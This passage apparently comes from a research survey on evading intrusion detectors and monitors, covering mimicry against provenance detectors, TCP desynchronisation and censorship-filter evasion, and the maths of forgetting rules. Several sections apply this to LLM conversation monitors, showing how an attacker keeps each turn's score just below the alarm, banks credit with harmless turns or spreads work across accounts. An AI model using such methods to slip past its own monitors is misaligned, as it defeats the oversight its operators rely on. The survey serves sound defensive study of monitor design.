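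Most of the experiments assumed that the attacker had access to the machine's logs, but in a live test the attacker knew only that the victim used Firefox and guessed which websites would look normal. The attack still fooled StreamSpot and UNICORN. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, though it ranked some of the attacker's harmless visits among the most unusual events. In another test, a combination of padding methods evaded all three detectors at once.

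### Judging each process by its origin

Goyal and colleagues suggested judging individual processes instead of the whole machine, so that harmless activity elsewhere would count for less. *R-CAID* (Goyal, Wang and Bates, 2024) did this and also linked every process directly to its root causes, the points where the chains of events leading to it began, however many steps lay between them. Intruders can imitate normal behaviour once they are inside, but they can't change how they got in, so a remote-login program that originates from a web page open in Firefox is suspicious whatever else it does.

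The team tested R-CAID against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, its training data and its test data. On one DARPA dataset, its score for ranking malicious processes above harmless ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. It could still catch every malicious process, but with a false positive rate of 10%, which would be hard to manage on a machine that runs thousands of processes. On the hardest dataset, it caught 52% of malicious processes with no false positives. Missing the rest may be acceptable, because an investigator needs only one to start from, and R-CAID found at least some in every attack.

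Other detectors also moved to judging individual nodes, but they didn't link those nodes to root causes as R-CAID does. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) attacked four of these detectors by making each malicious node resemble a harmless one of the same type that the detector already accepts. The table shows average recall on two collections of DARPA data, for an attacker who knows the detector.

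| Detector | Recall on E3, before and after | Recall on OpTC, before and after | False positive rate on OpTC, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 93% → 7% | 29% → 18% | 0% |
| NodLink | 83% → 11% | 66% → 3% | 4% |
| Threatrace | 98% → 12% | 78% → 72% | 63% |
| Magic | 99% → 2% | 75% → 61% | 44% |

The OpTC results are weak evidence of real resistance. Threatrace and Magic seem to resist the attack well there, but they also flagged about half of everything harmless, and Flash caught little even before the attack. Attackers who didn't know which detector they faced did less damage, reducing average recall across six datasets by between 20 percentage points for Flash and 53 for NodLink.

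Nasr and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could carry out the added events on a real Windows machine, and about 81% of them worked. They did not run a detector during that test, so it shows that the padding is feasible but not that the complete attack would go unnoticed. The recordings that all these studies share are another limitation. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the existing data for outdated attacks, short time spans and incomplete attack chains. Short recordings make it especially hard to judge a memory that is supposed to work over weeks.

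### Which changes cost the attacker more?

Detectors that read call arguments mostly changed what the attacker had to imitate, from a normal order of calls to normal argument values. Detectors that summarised whole graphs also made the attacker match the proportions of a machine's normal activity, which was easy because the attacker could add as much normal activity as necessary.

Return addresses more clearly made mimicry harder, since they removed some hidden traces and made others larger. Judging individual nodes also made crude padding less effective. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues across eight datasets, generic padding reduced Flash's average recall from 72% to 43%, and on one dataset 24 million added events made no difference. Padding chosen to suit the detector required more knowledge from the attacker, but it reduced average recall to 8%, and about 135,000 such events hid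 the attack completely on that same dataset.

R-CAID's use of root causes is the most promising change because it relies on a fact that the intruder can't alter afterwards. But the evidence for it comes from R-CAID's own designers, and R-CAID was not one of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

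## How did attackers exploit resets and limited memory in network monitors?

The detectors described so far get their events from the machine they protect, so they don't have to infer which events took place. A network monitor is an IDS that reads copies of the traffic between computers. It can watch many machines without slowing them, but it has to infer from the traffic what each machine has received.

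Much internet traffic, including most web pages and email, has long relied on TCP, a set of rules for delivering data reliably. The sender cuts the data into packets and gives each one a number that marks its place. Packets can get lost or arrive out of order, so the receiver sorts them, and the sender resends any that the receiver does not acknowledge. A monitor has to sort the packets too, or it would miss a suspicious phrase split between two of them. For each connection, it stores which two computers are communicating, which number should come next from each side, and any packets that arrived early.

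An attacker can hide from such a monitor by making its record differ from what the receiver has actually received. This is called desynchronisation, and unlike a mimicry attack, it doesn't require the attacker to imitate normal activity. A similar mismatch can arise when an LLM service shortens or restarts a conversation.

### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a monitor that only reads traffic can't avoid these mismatches, because the traffic contains too little information. A packet may pass the monitor and then get lost before it reaches the receiver, or the receiver may drop it because it has run out of memory. Operating systems also differ in which slightly malformed packets they accept. The monitor can only predict what the receiver will do, and an attacker can look for cases where the prediction is wrong.

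If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, the attacker can add material that only the monitor reads. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. If the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts, the monitor misses its contents, which they called evasion. Suppose someone sends a message about a picnic with each word in its own packet, and the monitor and the receiver disagree only about the packet containing "not". Leaving aside the numbering of the packets, they reconstruct these messages:

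| Who accepts the packet with "not" | Message the monitor reconstructs | Message the receiver reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the monitor (insertion) | The picnic is not cancelled | The picnic is cancelled |
| Only the receiver (evasion) | The picnic is cancelled | The picnic is not cancelled |

A designer could prevent the insertion by making the monitor stricter about which packets it accepts. But a stricter monitor rejects more packets that some receivers accept, which makes evasion easier. To prevent both, the monitor would have to process packets exactly as each receiver does.

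Some mismatches are ordinary bugs. For example, several products did not verify the checksum that shows whether a packet arrived undamaged. Careful design can't remove other mismatches. TCP allows a sender to repeat data, so an attacker can send two conflicting versions of the same stretch of data. Of the seven operating systems Ptacek and Newsham compared, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older version, while the other six let newer data replace it in some cases. Without information about the receiver's operating system, a monitor can't determine which version the receiver kept. The receiver's acknowledgement doesn't help, because it gives only a position in the data, which is the same for both versions.

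A monitor could raise an alarm whenever it detects strange traffic like this, which Ptacek and Newsham thought would be better than nothing. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, argued that this helps less than one might expect. The operator learns only that someone may be attacking, not how. Ordinary networks also carry a noticeable amount of harmless traffic with the same oddities, including repeated data that doesn't match the original, so the monitor would raise many false alarms.

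Ptacek and Newsham ran up to 27 tests on each of four popular network monitoring products. They sent a short piece of text that all four recognised as a known attack on web servers, varied how the packets carried it, and compared the alarms with what the receiving machine had read. They found ways to evade every product completely. None detected the text when its packets were split into smaller fragments, although splitting packets is a standard part of how the internet works.

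The number of failed tests is a poor guide to which product was best, because one bug could cause many failures. The researchers also had only limited access to one product, and another was a general monitoring engine that its makers did not sell as a finished IDS. But the tests show that the problem affected more than one product.

### What happens when the monitor stops?

An attacker can also try to crash or overload the monitor, which is a denial-of-service attack. A monitor that only reads copies of traffic fails open, so the traffic continues without protection when the monitor stops. A good firewall, which all traffic has to pass through, fails closed, so a crash stops the traffic too. This keeps attackers out, but it also lets anyone who can crash the firewall cut off its legitimate users.

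A network monitor is easier to overload than the machines it protects because it has to follow the traffic of all of them, while each machine handles only its own. An attacker can therefore exhaust the monitor's processor, memory, disk space or network capacity while the target is still running normally.

Some monitors respond to an alarm by blocking the attack's source address. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker can often forge this address. By faking an attack from an important server, the attacker could make the monitor cut the network off from that server. They advised operators not to automate responses to attacks that are easy to forge.

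### Normalising the traffic

Handley and colleagues' main proposal was a traffic normaliser, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the monitor and the receiver. The normaliser rewrites ambiguous packets so that they can be read only one way. For example, if two versions of the same data arrive, it can replace the later version with a copy of the earlier one, so that it makes no difference which version the receiver keeps.

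Handley and colleagues systematically reviewed the internet protocols and found more than 70 corrections of this kind. Some need no memory, such as removing an option from a packet where the protocol forbids it. Others require the normaliser to keep a record of each connection, so it needs a forgetting rule, which an attacker can target. The researchers examined what happens when a connection appears to end, when the device restarts, and when its memory fills up.

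### Resets that the receiver may ignore

A TCP connection normally ends with each side confirming that it has finished. A computer can also break off a connection with a single packet called a reset, which the other side does not confirm. A monitor has to delete the records of finished connections, or it will eventually run out of memory. But when it sees a reset, it can't tell whether the receiver will get the packet and accept it.

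If the monitor deletes its record of a connection after seeing a reset, but the connection is still open, the monitor can no longer interpret the rest of the conversation. If it keeps the record, it may have to keep it indefinitely. Handley and colleagues point out that harmless programs often end connections with resets too, so these records would pile up even without an attacker.

The products that Ptacek and Newsham tested handled resets differently. SessionWall-3 stopped recording as soon as it saw a reset. The researchers suspected that an attacker could use this to make it stop too early, but they did not test that. RealSecure ignored resets, so in the tests it could not follow a new connection that the same two computers opened with the same identifying details after the old one had ended.

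An attacker can also evade a monitor that ignores resets and instead deletes its record of any connection that has been silent for long enough. A TCP connection can stay open through hours of silence, so the attacker can pause until the monitor deletes the record and then continue. Ptacek and Newsham called this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film whose hero gets past an alarm system in a similar way. They described it as easy but did not test it.

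As a remedy, Handley and colleagues proposed checking with the receiver. After forwarding a reset, the normaliser sends the receiver a small packet that requires an answer. The receiver answers with an acknowledgement if it still has the connection open, or with a reset of its own if it has closed it. The normaliser deletes its record only when the receiver's reset arrives. An attacker on one side of the connection therefore can't make the normaliser delete its record unless the computer on the other side cooperates.

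This adds very little to legitimate traffic, usually one extra packet and one reply for each reset. If either is lost, the normaliser keeps a record it no longer needs, but Handley and colleagues expected this to be rare.

### Starting in the middle of a connection

When a monitor restarts, some connections are already in progress. It has no record of their earlier traffic or of the settings that the two computers agreed on when they connected. Handley and colleagues called this a cold start. Operators can't avoid cold starts, because they sometimes have to restart a monitor to change its configuration or to free memory that a bug has tied up. An attacker may also be able to force a restart by crashing the monitor. Otherwise, if an attacker just keeps a connection open for long enough, there is a good chance that the monitor will lose its record of it.

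A strict design can close this gap by rejecting every connection whose beginning it did not observe, as an earlier device, the TCP scrubber, did. But after a restart, the scrubber would have cut off every connection in progress, nearly all of which would normally belong to legitimate users.

In the alternative that Handley and colleagues suggested, the receiver's memory replaces the one that the normaliser has lost. They assumed that the normaliser stands between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one. When it sees a packet from an unknown connection, it does the following:

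1. If the packet comes from inside, the normaliser creates a record and lets the packet through.
2. If the packet comes from outside, the normaliser removes the data, forwards the empty packet to the internal computer, and stores nothing.
3. If the internal computer answers with an acknowledgement, the connection is real, and the normaliser creates a record.
4. If it answers with a reset or not at all, there is no connection to record.

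A legitimate sender will notice that the data did not arrive and send it again, so the user only experiences a short delay.

But the answer doesn't restore the multiplier that two computers can agree on when they connect, which scales the amount of data the receiver will accept at one time. The computers never repeat it later. Without it, the normaliser can't always tell whether the receiver will accept a packet, and Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer the multiplier. The normaliser could store it somewhere that survives a restart, or prevent all connections from using one. Preventing its use would slow fast, long-distance connections all the time, just to prepare for an occasional restart. Sites with a lot of such traffic might reasonably accept the risk instead.

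### Running out of memory

An attacker can also fill the monitor's memory on purpose, for instance by opening many connections or sending packet fragments that never form a complete packet. This is called state exhaustion, and it forces the monitor to stop working or delete something to make room.

Ptacek and Newsham noted that a monitor that deletes too few old records still runs out of memory, while one that deletes too many loses records it needs. They also noted that an attacker could flood the monitor with meaningless connections until it discarded the record of the one that mattered. This lets the attacker choose when the record is deleted instead of waiting for a timeout.

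Handley and colleagues tried to keep invented traffic from using up their normaliser's memory. The normaliser records a connection only after a computer on the trusted side has taken part in it. Packets sent to machines that don't exist therefore create no records, but an attacker can still flood the normaliser with real connections. The normaliser stores fragments of incomplete packets in a fixed amount of memory and discards the oldest when it is full. During a flood, some legitimate packets will also be lost, but Internet protocols allow for occasional losses, and TCP senders resend the missing data.

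Forgetting is much safer for a normaliser than for a monitor that reads copies. If a normaliser discards a fragment it was holding, the receiver never gets that fragment, so the two still have the same data. If a monitor discards its copy, the receiver still has the original, and the two are desynchronised.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, studied how high-speed devices that put packets back in order should behave under attack when their memory is fixed. They proposed limiting how much memory a single connection can use. An attacker can get around this limit by opening many connections, so when the memory is full, the device makes room by discarding data chosen at random. If the attacker's data takes up nine tenths of the memory, about nine out of ten random choices will remove the attacker's data. This makes the attack harder,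 but the remaining choices still disrupt legitimate connections, and an attacker who controls enough computers can do serious damage.

Keeping these records also became harder as networks grew faster. Handley and colleagues built a prototype normaliser that processed 100,000 packets per second in memory, and they estimated that a full version could keep up with a 100-megabit-per-second link. A few years later, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi reported in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* that the standards for such systems required records of a million connections. They saw the memory and processing needed for normalisation as a barrier at speeds above 10 gigabits per second, 100 times the speed of the earlier link. They proposed looking for signs of evasion without reassembling all the data.

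### Measurements on a national filter

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory tests or from reasoning about designs, but Wang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Your State is Not Mine*, measured failures in China's national internet filter, often called the Great Firewall, while it was in daily use. They wanted to help people read censored pages, so the "attacker" here is someone trying to visit a website. The filter works like the network monitors described above. It copies passing traffic, reconstructs the connections and searches them for banned words. It can't remove packets. When it finds a banned word, it sends false resets to both computers to break the connection, then disrupts new connections between them for 90 seconds.

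In April and May 2017, the researchers sent requests containing a banned word to 77 websites outside China from 11 locations in nine Chinese cities. They repeated each test 50 times. A request counted as successful if the website answered and the filter did not send a reset. They first tried methods from earlier research, each meant to corrupt the filter's record in a different way. The ranges in the table cover several variants of each method.

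| What the method tried to do | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary request) | 2.8% |
| Give the filter a false start to the connection | 6–7% |
| Make the connection appear to end normally | 8–11% |
| Make the connection appear to end with a reset | 63–73% |
| Send conflicting data out of order | 2–31% |
| Fill the filter's record with meaningless data first | 48–91% |

The 2.8% in the first row may result from overload, which would make it a small example of failing open. False resets still worked most of the time, almost twenty years after Ptacek and Newsham described the problem. False normal endings rarely worked, although earlier research had found that the filter deleted its record after either one.

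Wang and colleagues concluded that the filter had changed. It now seemed to ignore most normal connection endings. After a reset, it sometimes kept its record of the connection and used a later packet to work out its place. This is a sensible way to recover from lost packets, and it defeated some older evasion methods. But the user could influence which packet the filter used, so the recovery rule could itself desynchronise the filter from the connection.

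The researchers developed two new methods and improved two older ones to exploit this behaviour. The four methods had average success rates of 94.5% to 96.2% for requests from inside China, and 84.6% to 92.7% for requests from other countries to Chinese websites. A program that chose the best method for each website reached 98.3% from inside China. The filter caught only about 1% of the requests sent from inside China using the four methods. Most of the other failures were requests that received no answer, often because the misleading packets had also disrupted the website or other equipment on the way.

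These rates are good evidence that a large, working monitor could lose track of connections almost every time, but weaker evidence of why it did so. Wang and colleagues could only observe the filter from outside, so their description of its internal rules is a hypothesis that fits their tests. They also measured the new methods before the filter's operators had a chance to respond. The operators could make the filter trust a user's data only after the website had acknowledged it, which resembles the checks that Handley and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues thought this would make the filter much more complicated, and expected each side to keep adapting to the other.

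Li and colleagues (2017) measured how long such systems remember a connection. They tested devices that inspect traffic and treat some of it differently, and argued that these devices necessarily work with incomplete models because they can't see what the computers at either end have stored. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the study found that the Chinese filter discarded its record of a connection after 40 to 240 seconds, depending on the time of day. A commercial device in the laboratory did so after 120 seconds, or 10 seconds after a reset. For these systems, the pause that Ptacek and Newsham described would need to last a few minutes at most.

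Finding new mismatches no longer requires much expert work either. *SymTCP*, a 2020 system, analyses the code that a receiving computer uses to handle TCP to find packets that a monitor might treat differently from the receiving computer. It can produce tens of thousands of candidates in less than an hour. Tests of these candidates on the Chinese filter and on Zeek and Snort, two widely used open-source monitors, found both known and new ways to evade detection. Designers can use the same kind of search to test their own monitors, but a single serious mismatch left unfixed can be enough for an attacker.

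## What does each forgetting rule let through in principle?

Every forgetting rule lets some suspicious activity through without an alarm, so a monitor can follow a conversation perfectly and still miss an attack. For simple rules, we can calculate how much gets through. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named. The monitor scores each turn from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). An ordinary user averages 0.05 per turn. A careful attacker, who knows the rule and can roughly predict the scores, keeps every turn at 0.29.

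### Fading scores

Suppose the monitor keeps a running score S. At every turn, S loses a tenth of its value, and the monitor then adds the new turn's score x:

S(t) = 0.9 S(t − 1) + x(t)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches 3. Each turn, S loses a tenth of its value and gains that turn's score. If every turn scores x, S rises toward 10x, where the loss equals the gain. An attacker who scores 0.29 every turn therefore brings S close to 2.9 but never triggers the alarm. Over 1,000 turns, the attacker's scores add up to 290, almost a hundred times the alarm level.

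A score that never faded would catch this attacker at turn 11, when it reached 3.19, but it would also flag the ordinary user at turn 60, because 60 × 0.05 = 3. Kang, Caballero and Song (2007), in *Distributed Evasive Scan Techniques and Countermeasures*, describe the same problem in monitors that detect network scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses to find computers worth attacking. They call any rule that lowers a suspicion score an "amnesty policy" and point out that a detector without one will eventually flag every computer.

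Slower fading helps less than one might expect. If S keeps 99% of its value at each turn, it settles at 100 times the per-turn score x. The ordinary user would then trigger the alarm at turn 92, so the designer has to raise the alarm level. If the designer raises it tenfold, to 30, the attacker at 0.29 again stays below it. A longer memory does help in another way, because random ups and downs partly cancel over many turns, which lets the designer set the alarm closer to the ordinary user's level.

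### Windows

Wagner and Soto describe a window rule that raises an alarm at 6 mismatches in the last 20 comparisons, but their formula raises it only at the seventh. If the alarm comes at the sixth, an attacker can cause five mismatches in every 20 comparisons for as long as the program runs, or 250 in 1,000. If it comes at the seventh, the attacker can cause six in every 20, or 300 in 1,000.

They also model a detector that counts mismatches from the start and raises an alarm at the seventh. An attacker can cause only six mismatches without raising the alarm, however long the attack takes. But if harmless use causes one mismatch a day, the operator gets a false alarm every week.

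Windows measured in time have a similar weakness. The network monitor Snort used to flag any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) notes that a scanner could easily evade this rule by slowing down. An attacker in a hurry can use more source addresses instead, and Kang's team derived a formula for the tradeoff between scanning time and the number of source addresses. In one example, a network has 10,000 addresses, 30% of them in use, and the detector allows each source ten failed connections in 600 units of time. An attacker needs 700 source addresses to finish within 600 units, but only three to finish within 180,000.

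Operators still use plain counts. By default, Zeek (2026) reports a source after it has failed to reach 25 different combinations of computer and port (a numbered entry point for a service). The limit is 250 for computers inside the operator's network, because they produce more harmless failures. An attacker who has taken over one of those computers therefore gets ten times as many attempts.

### Averages and maxima

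An average can lose a serious warning very quickly. Suppose one turn scores 0.9 and the alarm level is 0.3. Three ordinary turns bring the average down to

(0.9 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.26

and the conversation passes. The maximum would stay at 0.9 however many harmless turns followed. The sum of the three highest scores would stay at 1.0.

However, the maximum and the sum of the top three scores both ignore persistence. If every turn scores 0.29, the maximum is the same after one turn as after a thousand, and the sum stops growing at 0.87, after the third turn. A single false alarm also keeps the maximum high for the rest of the conversation. If each harmless turn has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the alarm level, a monitor that uses the maximum will flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 turns, but about 63% of those with 1,000. An alarm level that works for short chats could therefore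 be useless for an agent that runs all day.

Corll's formula is meant to combine the benefits of both. It adds a persistence bonus of 0.45 times the share of suspicious turns, and it blocks the conversation if the total score reaches 0.7. If every turn matches a pattern worth 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 and the formula blocks the conversation. If only three turns in four match, the total is 0.64 and the conversation passes. Of the 54 attacks that the formula missed, 39 used only low-scoring patterns like this one and didn't repeat them often enough to reach 0.7.

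Recall also depended heavily on the multiplier. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole group of attacks then scored exactly 0.7. Real attacks would probably vary more than these synthetic ones, so recall would rise more gradually.

### Good behaviour as credit

A designer might try to protect ordinary users by subtracting a small allowance, say 0.1, from every turn's score before adding it to a running total. An ordinary turn then lowers the total by 0.05, so an ordinary user's total no longer drifts towards the alarm threshold.

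The total can now fall below zero, so a user can delay the alarm by behaving normally first. After 200 ordinary turns, the total is −10. If the user then starts an attack at 0.29 per turn, each turn adds 0.19, and the total takes 69 turns to reach 3. A new user who started the same attack would trigger the alarm after 16 turns, 53 turns sooner.

Researchers found this weakness in a well-known scan detector, threshold random walk (TRW). Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so their connections fail more often than those of harmless visitors. Jung and colleagues based TRW on this difference. For each outside computer, TRW calculates how likely its record of successes and failures would be for a scanner, divided by how likely it would be for a harmless visitor. Jung and colleagues assumed that 20% of a scanner's connections succeed, compared with 80% of a harmless visitor's.

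- After a failed connection, TRW multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
- After a successful one, it multiplies the ratio by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.
- If the ratio reaches 99, TRW classifies the computer as a scanner. If it falls to 1/99, TRW classifies it as harmless.

The ratio starts at 1. Four failures in a row raise it to 256, four successes in a row lower it to 1/256, and either value is enough for a decision.

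TRW was fast and had no time window for a slow scanner to exploit. On a day of traffic at a large research laboratory, it caught 96% of scanners, after an average of about four connections each. Two detectors that used simple counts caught 13% and 15%. The comparison somewhat favours TRW, because the researchers had identified many of the scanners by their high share of failed connections, which TRW also measures. They admitted this was nearly circular.

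But with these settings, every success cancels a failure. Jung and colleagues recognised that a scanner whose connections alternately succeeded and failed would never reach either limit, and that an attacker could mix in connections to servers they already knew existed. In their simulation, TRW also stopped examining a computer after classifying it as harmless, so an attacker who first connected to four known servers could then have scanned the rest of the network freely.

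Mell and Harang (2013) confirmed that an attacker who knows about TRW can scan a whole network at high speed from a single address without detection. They proposed three changes that require more computation and memory. An attacker can still evade the changed version, but only with several cooperating addresses and much more effort.

Kang and colleagues had already worked out how addresses could cooperate, even if the attacker knew no servers at the start. Each source address scans until the detector blocks it, then passes the working servers it has found to the next address, which connects to them to earn credit for more guesses. For a network of about 16.8 million addresses, they calculated that the attacker would in theory need 110 source addresses, compared with 9.5 million without cooperation. They did not scan a real network of that size.

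They suggested running TRW alongside a count over a time window. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, had similarly combined an improved version of this kind of test with limits on the connection rate. An attacker who faces both detectors has to be both slow and well behaved, and by Kang's estimate needs a number of source addresses proportional to the size of the network. The drawback is that the two detectors' false alarms add up.

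Another defence makes credit harder to earn. If the network sends false replies from unused addresses, most of the servers the attacker thinks are working don't exist, and connecting to them counts as a failure. Kang's team estimated that a coordinated scan would then need about twice as many source addresses as an uncoordinated one. An LLM monitor has no obvious equivalent, since anyone can write a harmless message, so it should treat harmless messages as only weak evidence of good intentions.

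### A floor at zero

The simplest way to stop users from saving up credit is to keep the total from going below zero. The result is a standard statistical test for change called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + x(t) − κ)

Here κ is the allowance, which is 0.1 in the example. After 200 ordinary turns, G is zero rather than −10, so the attack triggers the alarm after 16 turns, just as it would for a new user. The table compares the rules when every turn gets the same score.

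| Rule | Attacker at 0.29 | Ordinary user at 0.05 | Steady scores that never trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading score, alarm at 3 | Never flagged | Never flagged | Up to 0.30 |
| Average or maximum, alarm at 0.3 | Never flagged | Never flagged | Below 0.30 |
| Sum that never fades, alarm at 3 | Flagged at turn 11 | Flagged at turn 60 | Only 0 |
| CUSUM with κ = 0.1, alarm at 3 | Flagged at turn 16 | Never flagged | Up to 0.10 |

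The floor doesn't stop an attacker from offsetting a suspicious turn with ordinary turns afterwards. A turn at 0.29 raises G by 0.19, and four ordinary turns lower it by 0.20. An attacker who follows each suspicious turn with four ordinary ones is never flagged, but needs five times as many turns to do the same work.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied how much harm an attacker with full knowledge of such a monitor could still do. The monitors they studied protect equipment such as water-treatment plants by predicting each sensor reading from the physics of the plant and comparing it with the reported value. An attacker who controls a sensor can falsify its readings, but has to keep them close to the predictions to avoid detection.

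If the monitor judges each reading separately and raises an alarm at an error of τ, the attacker can falsify every reading by almost τ, for a total error of about Tτ over T readings. Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the alarm level τ only once. After that, each reading can be off by no more than κ, so the total error is about τ + Tκ. Since κ can be much smaller than the τ of a monitor without memory, CUSUM can keep the total error much smaller.

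Urbina and colleagues tested this on a room-sized water plant, where the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting too low a water level. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. Without memory, the monitor could prevent an overflow only at settings that caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, it could do so while raising about one false alarm every 170 minutes. Recall is always zero against an undetected attacker, so they compared monitors by how much damage the attacker could do per minute and how often false alarms occurred.

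*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor LLM agents for accidental failures. It uses CUSUM because each step of a slow drift looks normal compared with the one before, so a score with a short memory never reaches its alarm level.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually leads an LLM towards a harmful answer. Its monitor estimates each turn's risk from an LLM's internal activity and adds up the amounts by which the risk exceeds the average for harmless conversations. If the sum is high but still below the alarm level, the monitor simulates three more turns, once with typical attack messages and once with harmless ones, and raises the alarm early if the two simulations differ enough. On three collections of test conversations, the monitor raised the alarm on average a little over one turn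 before the LLM complied, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8%.

These attackers weren't trying to keep the sum low, so the results are little evidence of how the monitor would perform against attackers who were. Long conversations may also cause false alarms. Urbina's team chose κ so that the sum tends to fall during normal operation, whereas Yan and colleagues set κ equal to the harmless average. Their sum therefore doesn't tend to fall, and chance alone should push it to the alarm level if a harmless conversation is long enough. The conversations in one of the three collections average only about nine turns, which is probably too few to cause false alarms this way.

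### How fast can hidden harm grow?

If ordinary users scored exactly 0.05 on every turn, a monitor could notice the slightest excess at once. Real scores vary, and an attacker can hide in the variation. Suppose ordinary scores vary independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 0.1, and the monitor knows their true average. Over n turns, highs and lows partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n:

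0.1 × √n

Suppose the monitor remembers everything and raises an alarm when the total is more than three standard deviations above normal. Over n turns, an attacker can exceed the normal total by about 0.3√n without raising the alarm. If the monitor remembers only the last 100 turns, the attacker can add an excess of 3 in every 100 turns, because the monitor forgets the earlier ones.

| Turns | Hidden excess, full memory | Hidden excess, window of 100 turns |
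|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300 |

An attacker who continues for a hundred times as long gets a hundred times as much done against a monitor with a memory window, but only ten times as much against one with full memory. Making the window four times as long only halves the attacker's rate.

A fading score behaves like a window. If it keeps a share a of its value at each turn, the attacker's hidden excess per turn is about

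0.3 × √((1 − a) / (1 + a))

The attacker's rate is 0.069 when the score keeps 90% and 0.021 when it keeps 99%, so making the score fade ten times more slowly cuts the rate to about a third.

Full memory also lets an attacker save up credit, because its margin grows with the square root of n. After 10,000 normal turns, an attacker can use the whole margin of 30 in one short attack. CUSUM or a short window would catch that attack much earlier, so it makes sense to run one of them alongside a long-term total. The false alarms of both would add up, as with the scan detectors.

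*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves a closely related result about secret radio messages. A sender, Alice, wants to reach Bob without a listener, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Bob and Willie both receive her signal with random noise of constant strength, and Alice and Bob share a secret in advance. The amount of information Alice can safely send in n uses of the channel grows with the square root of n. If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

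An LLM monitor with full memory is roughly in Willie's position, and the variation in ordinary scores is the noise that hides the attacker. But the square-root limit depends on conditions that would be hard for a real monitor to meet. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that Alice can transmit at a constant rate if Willie is unsure how strong the noise normally is. Likewise, if the monitor's estimate of the average ordinary score could be wrong by 0.01, an attacker can add 0.01 to every turn's score. That adds up to 100 over 10,000 turns, more than three times the 30 in the table. The average probably differs between users by much more than 0.01, since a novelist's normal conversations may look more alarming than an accountant's.

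The calculation also treats turns as independent, which they rarely are. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that LLM monitors may need to look for changes in how each score depends on the ones before it. If high scores tend to come in runs, ordinary totals vary more, and the monitor has to allow a wider margin. An attacker can also spread 10,000 turns over 100 accounts and hide an excess of 3 in each, for a total of 300. Even a monitor that keeps each account's full history would then let through as much as one with a window of 100 turns.

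How much storage would a good memory need? Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, answered this for a monitor that has to decide between two explanations, for example attacker or ordinary user, and whose memory can be in only m different states. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, the long-run chance of a wrong verdict can't be reduced below

1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2))

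however much evidence arrives. The number γ measures how much a single observation can reveal. With TRW's assumptions, it is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Two states then give an error of at least 20%, and five states bring the limit down to 0.4%. Weak evidence requires more memory. If connections succeeded 55% of the time for harmless visitors and 45% for scanners, five states would leave an error of 31%, and the monitor would need 24 states to get below 1%.

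Even 24 states take only five bits to store, so storage is unlikely to limit an LLM monitor on a question this simple. But the theorem assumes independent observations and two fully known explanations. A monitor that doesn't know in advance which details will matter may have to store far more, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where an attacker chooses the observations.

### When one success is enough

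These totals matter only if harm builds up gradually. Urbina and colleagues point out that damage to industrial equipment can be large or small, while most attacks on information systems either succeed or fail. LLM misuse can be either kind. A click farm earns a little from each click, so a limit on its total activity also limits the harm. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs only one answer, and may get it while the total is still low. An attacker could also look for requests that do a lot of harm but score low, since the score measures how suspicious a turn looks, not how much damage it does.

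Memory can still limit the number of attempts. Corll cites research that found multi-turn attacks to be roughly equivalent to repeatedly trying a single-turn attack. Suppose each try scores 0.29 and has an independent 10% chance of success. With the score that never fades, the attacker gets ten tries before the alarm at turn 11, and a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. With the fading score, the attacker can keep trying indefinitely, and the chance is over 99% after 50 tries. Lowering the alarm level of the score that never fades from 3 to 1 would limit the attacker to three tries and a 27% chance, but the monitor would then flag the ordinary user at turn 20.

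## Can an attacker make a learned memory discard evidence?

Engineers set the forgetting rate of a window or a fading score in advance, but a monitor with learned forgetting, such as the recurrent guardrail DeepContext, can forget faster or slower depending on the message. DeepContext is a good case to study because Albrethsen and colleagues published its equations.

Not every monitor with a learned component forgets in this way. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists four others that reason across turns, including SafeDream, which updates its CUSUM total by a fixed rule.

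### From a message to a verdict

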